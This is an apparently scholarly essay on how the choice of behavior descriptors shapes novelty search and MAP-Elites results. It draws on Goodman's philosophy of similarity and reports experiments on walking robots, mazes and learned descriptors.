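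Goodman considers the natural fix of counting only important properties, or weighting properties by importance. He thinks similarity would still depend on who is comparing things and why, because importance varies with context and interests. His example is luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice shape, size and color, but the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination and ownership.

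Nelson Goodman compares similarity with motion. A claim that something moves is incomplete until someone names a frame of reference. A claim that two things are similar is also incomplete until someone names the respect in which they are similar, but the word "similar" then becomes unnecessary. For example, if two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilograms, we can simply say that both weigh 20 kilograms.

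Goodman also applies the point to behavior. Someone can throw a tennis ball at a barn door twice using quite different muscle movements, and whether that is the same action done twice depends on how one looks at it. A person who has just swatted a fly with a dance step, if told to do that again, might reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the step. A behavior descriptor specifies in advance which behaviors a search program should treat as the same.

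Like Goodman, Blumson concludes that properties need weights, but he allows a property's weight to come from how natural it is as well as how important it is. If some properties really are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone wants, then a search could in principle weigh differences correctly without reference to anyone's purposes. This disagreement is still open, and whether a search must be told which differences count depends partly on it.

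### The descriptor does the collapsing

When Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008, they had to explain why a search that rewards anything new would not wander forever or use enormous amounts of computation trying every possibility. They argued that "many points in the search space collapse to the same point in behavior space". In their maze, the control networks could grow without limit, so the search space was effectively infinite, but every robot finished somewhere inside the walls. Thousands of networks whose robots stopped at the same spot counted as one behavior.

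They credit much of this to the domain, which limits what a robot can do. The maze does limit where a robot can stop, but networks whose robots stop in the same corner still differ in route, speed and number of collisions. These networks count as one behavior only because the descriptor leaves those differences out. If the descriptor had been the complete list of a network's connections, almost every network would have counted as a different behavior.

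Lehman and Stanley's suggestion about checkers also depends on which differences count. A beginner that always loses to a strong opponent gets no useful guidance from winning and losing, so they propose that it try to lose in a different way each time, until it runs out of ways to lose. But two lost games can differ in length, in the pieces left on the board or in the opening moves. A program that judges difference by opening moves could lose in many different ways without learning to protect a piece.

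The damage-recovery robot in the previous section shows how much a descriptor can leave out. Its simulator took about 1,000 yes/no contact readings per gait, and the descriptor reduced them to six numbers, the share of time each leg spent on the ground. A robot that hops on all six legs at once and one that walks on three legs at a time can both have each leg down half the time. The two gaits then get the same descriptor and compete for the same cell. An axis for how often the legs are up or down together could have put them in separate cells.

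Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, amend the original explanation to say that the search is feasible when a descriptor collapses many *similar* points together. They count two candidates as similar if their descendants, after any number of generations of random changes, have the same chances of reaching each level of performance. Merging such candidates saves effort, because exploring from both would be redundant, but merging candidates with very different chances can hide the more promising one.

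Their example is a four-by-four grid of 16 candidates. The best one is in the top right corner, performance falls by one for each step away from it, and each offspring is either on its parent's square or on a neighboring one. The top left and bottom right corners are both three steps from the best candidate and, by symmetry, have identical prospects, so it makes sense for a descriptor to merge them. If the goal moves to the bottom right corner, the same descriptor merges the best candidate with the worst one, six steps away, although the candidates and the mutations have not changed.

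The best available account of which differences a novelty search can safely ignore refers to the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson do not offer it as a design tool. They note that computing the prospects it relies on is infeasible on any real problem, and that anyone who knew them would have no optimization problem left. In practice, the designer guesses which differences to ignore.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls characterizing behaviors the most challenging aspect of novelty search. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the standard behavior space as hand-designed and tailored to each problem using prior knowledge of the system and the task.

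### Uniform sampling, and uniform in what

A more technical defense of neutrality starts from the claim by Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in behavior space. This would be valuable because a program can vary only a robot's settings and cannot sample behaviors directly.

The novelty score suggests why a search for difference might not need to be told which differences count. It favors sparse regions of behavior space, so the search keeps producing offspring from them until no region is much sparser than the rest. This seems neutral because every behavior gets an equal chance.

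However, the result rests on a model of the algorithm that Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx found consistent with one classical novelty search experiment, which is weaker than a proof for every case. The claim is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee an even spread after any particular number of trials. The behavior space must also be bounded, because no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded one. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) asked what happens after the search reaches those bounds, and hypothesized that it keeps favoring evolvable candidates, roughly those whose offspring behave in varied ways.

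"Uniform" means that equal areas get equal shares, and the descriptor determines which areas are equal.

Suppose a user sorts robots by height into an archive of ten equal cells, from 0 to 1 meter. Robots 0.05 and 0.25 meters tall fall in the first and third cells, so the archive keeps both. Another user sorts them by height squared, also using ten equal cells from 0 to 1. The two robots now have values of 0.0025 and 0.0625, so both fall in the first cell and the archive keeps only the better one.

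The second user's choice is reasonable. Among robots of the same shape, surface area grows with the square of height, so sorting by squared height in effect sorts them by surface area. Both users have recorded the same information, since anyone can compute height from its square, and their measures differ only in how far apart they place the robots.

| | Axis is height | Axis is height squared |
|---|---|---|
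| Heights that share the first cell | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to about 0.32 |
| Heights that share the last cell | 0.90 to 1 | about 0.95 to 1 |
| Robots of 0.05 and 0.25 | Different cells | Same cell |
| Robots of 0.91 and 0.96 | Same cell | Different cells |
| Share of robots under 0.5 if sampling is uniform | 50 percent | 25 percent |

If robot height is scaled from 0 to 1, a search that samples uniformly over height returns twice as many robots shorter than 0.5 as a search that samples uniformly over height squared. Squaring also changes the distances that novelty search rewards. Robots with heights of 0.05 and 0.25 are as far apart as robots with heights of 0.75 and 0.95. After squaring, the gap between the short robots is 0.06 and the gap between the tall ones is 0.34, so the tall robots count as much more different from each other.

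Goodman anticipated this problem with the example of musical pitch, a seemingly simple quality that can be ordered in several legitimate ways. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but musicians hear the two Cs as the same note.

### The distance is a choice too

Two people can agree on the descriptor and its scale and still disagree on how to measure distance. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, show the consequences of this choice with a behavior space in which the only reachable behaviors lie on a spiral. By their formula, the spiral has 15 turns and is about 44 units long, but fits inside a circle less than one unit in radius. Near the outside, two points on neighboring turns are about 0.06 apart in a straight line but up to 5.7 apart along the curve.

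The experiment compared four versions of novelty search without an archive. Distance was measured either in a straight line or along the spiral, and random changes either pushed outward on average or favored neither direction. Each version had 20 runs of 1,000 generations with a population of 30. Only the version with distance along the spiral and unbiased changes covered the whole spiral. With straight-line distance or outward-biased changes, the search favored the outer turns.

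An archive helped only if it was large. With straight-line distance and biased changes, an archive without a size limit covered the whole spiral, because the search first spread outward and then turned back toward the center. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed, and single runs succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000. This is one small, artificial space, and Salehi and colleagues concede that some of their findings may not carry over to spaces with more dimensions. But it does show that the search doesn't automatically tend toward even coverage.

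It also suggests a partial answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The distance along the curve is arguably the right one, because it follows the behaviors that the system can produce. But Salehi and colleagues consider learning this distance impractical in real problems. It also still depends on the scale of the axes. Squaring one of them would lengthen some stretches of the spiral and shorten others.

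Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that novelty search does have an objective, which is to find a good archive. A good archive covers the space, so that no point is far from a stored solution, and is well packed, so that no two stored solutions are close together. He tested simplified versions of the algorithm on candidates made of five unbounded numbers, with 50 runs of 500 generations for each setting. In every version with a separate population, the archive eventually stopped expanding and only filled in the space it already covered.

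Wiegand measured distance between candidates rather than between their behaviors. He says this doesn't matter for his purpose, because he was testing whether an objective exists, not what it looks like in a given problem. Its form does depend on the distance measure, since "far" and "close" appear in both halves of the definition. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes, more harshly, that the exploration, diversity and final reward in novelty search all rely on the practitioner's beliefs.

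The practitioner's beliefs do not fully determine what the search finds. For example, the people who chose the axes for a six-legged robot were surprised when it crawled on its elbows.

### What could weigh differences instead of a person

Watanabe's proof doesn't require the weights to come from people, and they might come from physics. Some philosophers hold that only a small set of properties is real, such as the charges and masses of particles, and that the rest are just ways of talking. Blumson doubts that this helps, because ordinary objects don't usually resemble one another in their charges and masses.

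Blumson also shows that simple rules for reducing the number of predicates tend to fail. In the example of the two feet, keeping only the predicates that some posture satisfies removes the one that is never true, but every pair of postures still shares four. Keeping only the four complete descriptions, such as "left foot down and right foot up", leaves every pair sharing none. Under both rules, all pairs are equally alike. He argues that David Armstrong's influential theory, which lies between these extremes, also leaves every pair sharing none.

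For a robot, physics narrows the choice of which differences count but doesn't settle it. Physics rules out many behaviors and makes some differences hard to ignore, such as the one between standing and falling over. But the order in which the feet land is as physical as the share of time they spend on the ground, and physics doesn't determine which of the two should count.

Using survival as the criterion looks more promising. Bears and bacteria don't compete for the same food, and no one had to define the axes of an ecosystem to keep them apart. Lehman and Stanley note that nature preserves a novel creature as long as it meets minimal conditions for living and reproducing. A program can copy this, and some later methods drop the descriptor entirely. Someone still has to write the conditions for survival or build the simulated world, but these choices are further from the result, and it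 is harder to read a purpose into them. I see nothing wrong in principle with this answer to the claim that a person must always name the differences.

Some features may matter for almost any purpose. The pilot, the owner and the bystander judge luggage by different features, but none of them cares about the thread count of the lining. Where a robot ends up, how much energy it uses and whether it falls over matter in a great many jobs. A descriptor built from such features is much less arbitrary than Watanabe's theorem might suggest, but choosing it still requires a guess about which jobs will come up. For the robot arm, the gripper's final position was a poor choice under two kinds of damage. People who agree that height matters must also still decide whether to space the cells by height or by its square.

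The best practical defense of choosing features is that it specifies less than choosing a goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that a designer has to know which features affect performance, but not how they affect it. In a maze, a designer can choose final position as the feature without knowing the way through, but would need to know it to reward the right intermediate steps. People do specify less this way, and the 13,000 gaits of the six-legged robot show how much they can leave to the search.

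Even a weaker specification can do harm. A user can ignore unwanted solutions after the run, but cannot recover those the search discarded because the descriptor lacked an axis to distinguish them from others in the same cell.

### A test for whether a specification has gone

If every search for variety has to weigh some differences above others, three questions are more useful than whether a method is free of choices. They apply equally to methods whose descriptors come from a formula or a trained model and to methods without descriptors.

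1. **Which choices remain?** The candidates are the signals that the program records, the features it computes from them, their scale, the distance between them, and the tolerance within which two behaviors count as the same. As Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain, an archive needs some such tolerance even if it has no grid.
2. **Who or what made each choice?** It may have been a person, the problem itself, or a model. If it was a model, the question passes to whoever chose its training data and what it was trained to do.
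3. **Does the choice reflect human purposes?** One way to find out is to ask whether someone with a different purpose would have chosen differently, and whether the search would then have kept different solutions. Often only a second run with the alternative can settle the last part.

| Choice | Who or what made it | Would another purpose change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact shares run from 0 to 1 | The arithmetic of shares | No |
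| Contact shares as the six axes | Cully and colleagues | Yes, a student of hopping would want to know whether the legs match |
| Five values per axis | Cully and colleagues | Perhaps, but the computing budget matters more |
| Height and not height squared | The user | Yes, if surface area matters more |
| Straight-line distance on the spiral | Salehi and colleagues, as a test of common practice | Yes, if only reachable behaviors matter |

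The second and third questions can have different answers. A programmer who sets a sampling interval of 30 milliseconds has made a choice, but possibly the same one they would make for any purpose. When a model learns its features from pictures that people have labeled, nobody picks the axes, but the labels still bring human purposes into the archive. Replacing a handwritten formula with learned features removes a specification only if the data doesn't bring back the same purposes.

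## Testing how far results depend on the chosen descriptors

It is partly a matter of judgment whether someone with a different purpose would have picked a different descriptor, but running the search again with that descriptor can settle whether it would have changed what the search kept. Researchers have run parts of this test, and their results seem to conflict. A walking robot recovered from damage about equally well with almost any descriptor, but in some mazes a search with one descriptor succeeded and a search with another nearly always failed.

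### How to run the test

The test changes the descriptor and nothing else.

1. Before looking at any results, list the descriptors to compare. Include the original, a few that people with other purposes might choose, and some that a program draws at random from a long list of measurable quantities. The random ones imitate a user with no insight into the problem.
2. Keep the search space, the performance measure, the simulator, the length of a trial and the number of trials the same. Keep the number of cells the same too, as far as possible.
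3. Build several archives with each descriptor, using a different random seed (the number that starts the random generator) each time. Draw a new random descriptor for each archive.
4. Score each archive on the other descriptors' axes. This means measuring every stored solution with every descriptor, placing it in the other grids, and calculating coverage and QD-score there.
5. Use each archive for the downstream task.
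6. Spend the same number of trials on an ordinary optimization algorithm and on random candidates, as baselines.

An invented example shows what step 4 adds. Suppose an archive of gaits sorted by foot contact fills 80 percent of its own grid but only 30 percent of a grid over body tilt, while an archive sorted by tilt fills 75 percent of its own grid and 70 percent of the foot-contact grid. Searching for variety in tilt has also produced variety in foot contact, but not the reverse, so a user who might need both should sort by tilt. *Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity*, an early study of this kind, compares algorithms that follow different measures of diversity, or none, and scores the results on several measures.

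Changing the descriptor while keeping everything else fixed can favor the original descriptor, because people have usually tuned the other settings to suit it. Cully and colleagues chose their distance scale $\rho$ using maps sorted by foot contact, and a distance of 0.4 may mean something quite different in another behavior space. The fairest comparison is probably to run the test twice, once with the same settings and once with equal effort spent on tuning each descriptor. If archives with the same descriptor but different seeds differ as much as archives with different descriptors, the test hasn't shown that the choice of descriptor affects the results.

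### Eleven descriptors for a walking robot

Cully and colleagues ran much of this test on their six-legged robot, in simulation. They wrote 11 descriptors, ten with six numbers and one with three. They made a twelfth by pooling all 63 numbers ($10 \times 6 + 3$) and drawing six at random, without repeats.

They gave each map 3 million trials instead of the 40 million behind the main results. Each six-number descriptor had five values per axis, or 15,625 cells, and the three-number descriptor had twenty, or 8,000 cells. They built eight maps for each of the 11 descriptors and 20 for the random one, which they apparently drew anew for each map.

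The downstream task was recovery from the loss of a leg. They removed each of the six legs in turn and repeated the recovery ten times with every map, for a total of 480 runs for each written descriptor and 1,200 for the random one. To imitate the errors of the real robot's camera, they multiplied each measured speed by a random factor that averaged 0.95. The table gives the median speed of the best gait found, in meters per second. The bracketed ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, if they follow the convention in the rest of the article.

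| Descriptor | What its numbers record | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot contact (the original) | Share of time each leg touches the ground | 0.241 (0.19–0.29) | 0.277 (0.24–0.34) |
| Orientation | Share of time the body is turned each way in pitch, roll and yaw | – | 0.274 (0.22–0.32) |
| Displacement | Share of time the body moves each way along three axes | – | 0.264 (0.18–0.32) |
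| Total energy | Energy each leg uses, out of the most available | – | 0.274 (0.19–0.33) |
| Relative energy | Each leg's share of the energy that all legs use | – | 0.273 (0.20–0.32) |
| Deviation | How far the body strays from steady travel in a straight line | 0.241 (0.14–0.31) | 0.287 (0.21–0.34) |
| Total force | Force each leg puts on the ground, out of the most possible | 0.237 (0.15–0.30) | 0.299 (0.25–0.35) |
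| Relative force | Each leg's share of the force that all legs apply | 0.204 (0.08–0.31) | 0.266 (0.15–0.35) |
| Lower-leg pitch | Average pitch of each lower leg while it touches the ground | – | 0.271 (0.21–0.34) |
| Lower-leg roll | The same for roll | 0.235 (0.14–0.31) | 0.268 (0.17–0.34) |
| Lower-leg yaw | The same for yaw | – | 0.255 (0.18–0.32) |
| Random | Six of the 63 numbers above | 0.232 (0.14–0.30) | 0.274 (0.21–0.34) |

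For the six descriptors with no exact figure after 17 trials, Cully and colleagues state only that the median was within 17 percent of foot contact's. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but none exceeded 0.04 meters per second after 17 trials or about 0.02 after 150. After 150 trials, total force did better than foot contact. Every descriptor led to faster gaits than the hand-designed one. The team also built eight maps sorted by body orientation and used them in 80 further runs on the physical robot, both undamaged and with an unpowered leg. They describe the results as "qualitatively unchanged" and conclude that the choice of dimensions isn't critical, although knowledge of the problem can help.

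This is the best evidence that the exact choice of descriptor can matter little. Even the random descriptor, whose six numbers nobody selected for the task, lost only 0.009 meters per second after 17 trials. This strongly suggests that the robot's recovery did not depend on its designers picking a clever descriptor.

But people wrote all 63 candidates for a walking robot. Of the 63 numbers, 48 describe a single leg, and the damage in the test was always a missing leg. A random draw of six contains about 4.6 single-leg numbers on average, and only about one draw in 13,600 contains none. So a "random" descriptor was nearly certain to sort gaits by what individual legs do. A list compiled without insight into walking might have included the temperature of each motor or the position of the left front foot after two seconds.

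Recovery speed also does not distinguish well between descriptors. The team's comparison with searches that had no map showed that most of the gain comes from having any map at all, so the choice of descriptors can change recovery speed only a little.

The relative-force descriptor suggests that the task was undemanding. Its six shares must add up to 1, so if the program rounds each share to the nearest of the five allowed values, only 420 of the 15,625 cells can hold a gait, and all gaits in which every leg supplies more than an eighth of the force compete for a single cell. The relative-energy descriptor has the same flaw. Yet after 150 trials it was only 0.004 behind foot contact. A few hundred fast and varied gaits seem to be enough to make up for a lost leg, and many descriptors will supply that many.

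The medians also don't show the worst recoveries, which may matter more for a robot that has to get home on the first attempt. After 17 trials, about one recovery in twenty was slower than 0.19 meters per second with foot contact, 0.14 with the random descriptor, and 0.08 with relative force.

Cully and colleagues did not measure how varied each map's behaviors were along the descriptors used to build the other maps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the map sorted by foot contact holds much variety in body tilt, which would matter to a user with another task in mind.

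### How a descriptor can stop a search

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested novelty search in an artificial world simple enough for them to know exactly which differences mattered. Each candidate was a set of four points on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. All four points started in one corner, and each mutation could move a point by up to three squares along each axis. The search succeeded when the first point reached the opposite corner, and the other three had no effect on success. They ran each version 70 times, with a limit of 2 million evaluations per run.

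| What the descriptor recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| Three points | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| Only the point that mattered | Success after 63,440 evaluations on average |
| The same point, with positions on either side of the start-to-goal diagonal counted as equal | Success after 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The same point, with positions on either side of the other diagonal counted as equal | 64 of 70 runs failed |

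The first two rows show the problem with a descriptor that records too much. The search wasted effort on new arrangements of points that could never help. The 63 candidates for the walking robot largely avoided this problem because nearly all of them related to walking.

The last two rows are more instructive because the two descriptors merge the same number of positions, leaving behavior spaces of equal size. Folding the grid along the start-to-goal diagonal merges positions with equal prospects, as in Kistemaker and Whiteson's four-by-four example. Folding it along the other diagonal merges the goal with the start. A candidate that comes close to the goal then has the same descriptor as one that stayed near the start, so novelty search does not reward it. Since both descriptors ignore equally many differences, the harm came from which differences the second one ignored.

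Kistemaker and Whiteson then tested simulated robots in three mazes, again with 70 runs each. They compared two descriptors, the robot's final position and its position at eight moments along the way. The two did equally well in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, and final position did better in their medium maze. Final position did substantially worse in a new star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, where many robots got stuck and very different routes ended in nearly the same place.

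The results in the medium and hard mazes fit Kistemaker and Whiteson's prediction that dropping the earlier positions helps only if they carry information the final position does not. In the hard maze, the earlier positions mostly tracked the final one. The star maze result did not fit, and the researchers call it puzzling. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may in general be as difficult as solving the problem itself, and that novelty search relies on a kind of prior knowledge tied to the performance measure it ignores.

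That verdict is somewhat harsh, because their experiments concern novelty search without any performance measure, and a quality-diversity algorithm can rely on its performance measure when the descriptor is poor. They also used small problems from 2011, where one good descriptor (final position) was easy to guess. A program can instead be used to find the descriptor, and *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016) reports that descriptors found this way beat hand-coded ones in a series of simulated mazes.

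### Descriptors that point toward the goal

Two studies from the University of Central Florida examined whether the performance measure can make up for a poor descriptor. Pugh and colleagues introduced the idea of alignment in 2015. A descriptor is aligned with quality if finding new behaviors also tends to improve performance. Final position in a maze is aligned, which helped novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. The number of legs on a simulated creature is unaligned, because having seven legs instead of six doesn't make it walk better.

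Two properties help predict alignment. Solutions with the same descriptor should perform about equally well, and the best performance in neighboring regions of behavior space should be similar.

The first study used one fairly easy maze and found that unaligned descriptors often slowed the discovery of passable solutions. It always measured diversity on the same descriptor that drove the search. The same group's follow-up, *Quality Diversity*, separates the descriptor that drives the search from the one used to measure diversity, which makes it one of the cleaner published comparisons of descriptors.

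The simulated robots drove at constant speed and could only steer. One descriptor was the robot's final position. The other, the direction descriptor, recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of its run. That gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible behaviors, and a robot could show any of them without reaching the exit. The researchers assumed that the user wanted variety in direction, so they calculated every QD-score on the direction grid, whichever descriptor the search had used. Each score counted the best robot the search had ever found for each cell, including any that its archive had not kept.

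During the search, the researchers measured performance by the straight-line distance to the exit, which is misleading in a maze. For the final scoring, they used the shortest route a robot could drive.

They compared 15 treatments. Five algorithms each used position in one treatment and direction in another, four treatments combined both descriptors, and one followed only the distance to the exit. Each treatment had 20 runs in each of three mazes, for 900 runs in all. The small maze had a single trap around the starting point. The two "gauntlets" were harder because they chained several mazes, each about as hard as the small one, along four routes and set strict time limits. Some routes were easier than others in the asymmetric gauntlet, while all four were equally hard in the symmetric one.

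| Maze | Only direction drives the search | Only position drives the search | Both drive the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Best algorithm among the top scores | Lower scores | Among the top scores |
| Asymmetric gauntlet | About level with position | About level with direction | Highest score |
| Symmetric gauntlet | Early rise, then stuck at a low score | Significantly higher than direction | Best one level with the best position-only search |

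Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that users who wanted robots that differed in direction got a better collection by searching for robots that differed in final position. On both gauntlets, searches driven by direction alone were even worse at finding the exit than the search that simply followed the distance. In the symmetric gauntlet, 100 such runs found two solutions in total. All treatments that included position did significantly better than the search that followed the distance.

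MAP-Elites can combine two descriptors simply by keeping two grids, taking equal numbers of parents from each, and offering every new solution to both. The combined method that did best across the three mazes was a form of novelty search with three separate scores, for novelty in position, novelty in direction, and performance relative to robots with similar directions. In the symmetric gauntlet, however, the best searches driven by position alone made more progress toward solving all four routes than any of the combined ones.

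The statistical tests are lenient because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. They say they want to highlight likely differences rather than establish a ranking. But the collapse of the direction-driven searches is too large to be due to chance.

Adding a second descriptor as a remedy means that people specify more. Calling final position aligned requires knowing that the task is to reach a location, so the search worked on the hardest maze because people had put knowledge of the goal into the descriptor.

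These results also suggest why the choice of descriptor mattered so little for the walking robot. Its performance measure was probably not very deceptive, since MAP-Elites found fast gaits with every descriptor after 3 million trials. The direction descriptor also worked well in the small maze and failed only when the mazes got harder. Swapping descriptors on an easy problem can therefore make the choice look unimportant. *Quality Diversity* proposes first running an ordinary search that follows only the performance measure. If it keeps succeeding, the problem is easy and an unaligned descriptor will probably do. If it fails, the next step is to run novelty search with the candidate descriptor alone, which should at least beat the ordinary search if the descriptor is aligned enough to help.

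### How many cells, and along how many axes

Two archives with the same descriptor can still differ because one has more cells. Kistemaker and Whiteson tested how coarse the cells can be by grouping the squares of an artificial grid into blocks that each counted as one behavior. As a rule of thumb, they found that the search slowed sharply once blocks became wider than the largest mutation. When a mutation could move a point by up to three squares, the slowdown came between block widths of two and five squares. It came between five and ten for mutations of up to six squares, and between ten and twenty for mutations of up to twelve. All candidates inside a block count as the same, so the search there is no better than random, and small mutations seldom carry a candidate out of a large block. Coarser blocks never made the search faster.

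Cells that are too small cause a different problem, because a limited number of trials can't fill them all. Each extra axis multiplies the number of cells, so a user can't add every descriptor that might matter. With five values per axis, joining foot contact and body orientation into one twelve-number descriptor would give 244 million cells. Forty million trials would fill less than a fifth of them, even if every trial landed in a different cell.

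The Voronoi-cell version of MAP-Elites, which Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret introduced in 2018, avoids this multiplication because the user chooses the number of cells directly. Before the search starts, a program spreads that many center points evenly over the behavior space. It can do this by scattering many random points, assigning each to its nearest center, moving every center to the average of its points, and repeating the last two steps until the centers settle. During the search, each new solution belongs to the cell whose center is nearest to its descriptor. Everything else works as in ordinary MAP-Elites.

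When the number of cells is fixed, adding axes makes the cells coarser, because the same cells have to cover a larger space. The last column shows the average number of divisions per axis with 10,000 cells, which is the $n$-th root of 10,000 for $n$ axes.

| Axes | Grid cells with five values per axis | Trials per grid cell, out of 40 million | Divisions per axis with 10,000 Voronoi cells |
|---|---|---|---|
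| 2 | 25 | 1.6 million | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 320,000 | 22 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 2,560 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 244 million | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 63 | about $10^{44}$ | practically none | 1.2 |

The search would run on 10,000 Voronoi cells with a descriptor made of all 63 numbers for the walking robot, but the cells would barely divide each axis. Two gaits that differ greatly in one number and little in the rest would usually share a cell.

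The Voronoi version also makes results depend on how the axes are scaled. In a grid, measuring a robot's height in centimeters instead of meters changes nothing if the cell boundaries are converted too. When each solution goes to the cell with the nearest center, the same change can move it to a different cell, because an axis with larger numbers counts for more in the distance. People who use this version have to scale the axes deliberately and should reuse the same centers for every run they want to compare.

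In *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*, Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues (2025) tested this version of MAP-Elites with four cell counts, keeping the same six-number descriptor throughout. They simulated a six-legged robot with one or two legs locked in a retracted position and compared five types of controller, with 20 runs of 40 million trials for each combination. The best controller was a neural network evolved by NEAT, the algorithm Lehman and Stanley used in their mazes. Its QD-score, reported on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, was 0.89 with 5,000 cells, 0.90 with 10,000, 0.78 with 20,000 and 0.74 with 40,000. Three of the five controller types scored highest with 10,000 cells, one with 5,000 and one with 40,000.

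Pouroullis and colleagues attribute the advantage of small maps to stronger competition, since fewer cells mean more rivals for each. But the controller mattered much more than the cell count. With 10,000 cells, the five controllers scored between 0.10 and 0.90. Someone who varied only the descriptor on this robot could easily miss the larger effect of the controller, which people chose before the descriptor.

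Like Kim's 2026 work on trial length, this study varied other settings and kept the descriptor fixed. Neither can show whether the 2015 result, that almost any descriptor works, also holds for controllers that react to sensors.

### How a bad descriptor shows itself

An archive can have full coverage and still hold poor solutions. In the small maze, most of the 20 runs of plain MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Three runs scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although each had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots that drove around inside the trap at the start, facing each combination of directions in turn.

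Coverage also needs a baseline. The random controllers that Cully and colleagues tried filled about 55 percent of the foot-contact grid with gaits that hardly moved the robot, so 60 percent coverage of that grid would be weak evidence that a search had done anything useful.

Very different behaviors in one cell are harder to spot, because the archive keeps only the best solution in each cell. One way to find them is to build several archives with different seeds and compare the solutions in matching cells on other measures. If a cell holds a hopping gait in one archive and a walking gait in another, the descriptor has merged the two. Some merging is desirable, as Kistemaker and Whiteson's first diagonal shows, and it is a fault only when the downstream task depends on the difference.

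*Blending Notions of Diversity for MAP-Elites* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2019) shows that search methods with similar scores on the same grid can differ in ways those scores don't capture. The study evolved soft robots made of up to 125 small blocks and sorted them by two features of the body, the share of the space filled and the share of one material. Ordinary MAP-Elites picked parents at random, while four variants used the same grid but favored parents that had moved along unusual or unexpected paths. After 300,000 evaluations and 10 runs each, all five versions had the same coverage, and their QD-scores did not differ significantly. Yet the variants' robots moved along more varied paths, while ordinary MAP-Elites produced more varied bodies when compared block by block.

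The same experiment shows a third warning sign, which is that a different search finds a much better best solution. The best robot from ordinary MAP-Elites scored 8.38 on average, while the best from the strongest variant scored 12.80. In the gauntlets, the direction-driven searches did worse than an algorithm that optimized only for distance to the exit and ignored variety. Doing worse than plain optimization doesn't prove that the descriptor is at fault, since a quality-diversity search also spreads its trials over thousands of cells. The descriptor becomes the likelier cause if many more evaluations do not close the gap. In the symmetric gauntlet, the direction-driven searches leveled off at a low score well before they had used their million evaluations.

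None of these checks would have caught the problem with the robot arm, whose maps worked for all but two kinds of damage. The team found the missing poses only because it happened to try those two. A downstream test can therefore reveal only problems that affect the tasks it includes, and it probably helps if someone other than the descriptor's designer chooses those tasks.

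## Learning descriptors instead of choosing them

A program can also learn a descriptor from data, such as records of which behaviors solved earlier tasks, a robot's sensor readings, or the situations a controller passes through. In studies that compared learned descriptors with hand-made ones, the learned ones usually did about as well or better, although the studies used different measures of performance.

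### Learning from mazes already solved

In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Elliot Meyerson, Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen look for a single descriptor for a family of mazes. They start from a long, general-purpose descriptor and use solved mazes to learn which of its numbers matter.

Each maze is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five internal walls. The agent has six yes/no sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. It can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it has 200 steps to reach the goal. For each combination of sensor readings, the long descriptor records the fraction of times the agent chose each action. If an agent had the same readings four times and turned left three times, its number for turning left is 0.75. For readings it never had, each of the three actions gets one third. Ten yes/no sensors allow at most 1,024 combinations,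 so the descriptor has at most 3,072 numbers.

The learning works as follows.

1. Run novelty search with the long descriptor on many training mazes, with up to 10,000 evaluations per maze.
2. Whenever a run solves its maze, save the behavior of the first agent it evaluated and the behavior of the agent that reached the goal.
3. Give each number in the descriptor a weight that reflects how much successful agents differ from first agents on it.
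4. On new mazes, multiply each number by its weight and run novelty search with the result.

The weight of number $k$ is

$$w_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left|s_k-\bar{\imath}_k\right|^{p}$$

where $S$ is the set of successful behaviors, $s_k$ is the value of number $k$ in one of them, and $\bar{\imath}_k$ is its average among the first agents. The exponent $p$ exaggerates the differences, and the main tests set it to 8. Suppose there is only one successful agent, and it turns left at a dead end 80 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the first agents. In some other situation, it turns left 35 percent of the time, against 30 percent. The differences are 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of ten to one. After raising both to the eighth power, the ratio is a hundred million to one, so novelty search practically ignores the second number.

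Meyerson and colleagues tested the weighted descriptor on six families of mazes, with 5,000 new mazes in each. They compared it with a search guided by distance to the goal and with novelty search on three other descriptors: the agent's final position, its sequence of actions, and the long descriptor without weights. Search with the weighted descriptor solved the most mazes in all six families. Its lead was largest in the hardest family, where the route to the goal was long, some outer walls were missing, and randomly placed trees surrounded the maze.

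The forest mazes show how the weights work. In them, the agent has six extra sensors that detect trees, which have nothing to do with reaching the goal. Without weights, the long descriptor did better than the other baselines in the maze families without trees but only roughly matched them in the forest. Irrelevant points similarly slowed the search in Kistemaker and Whiteson's experiments. The best training mazes for the forest had all their outer walls, so agents there never detected a tree. Every number about trees therefore stayed at one third for both the first agents and the successful ones, and its weight came out as zero.

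The weights also make sense. Most of the ten numbers with the largest weights describe moves that go against the obvious route to the goal, and most of the ten with the smallest describe moves that cannot occur on a shortest route.

This 2016 result comes from small grid mazes. The descriptor can double in length with every added yes/no sensor, so the method doesn't suit a robot with dozens of continuous readings. The method also has nothing to learn from unless the long descriptor solves at least one of the training mazes.

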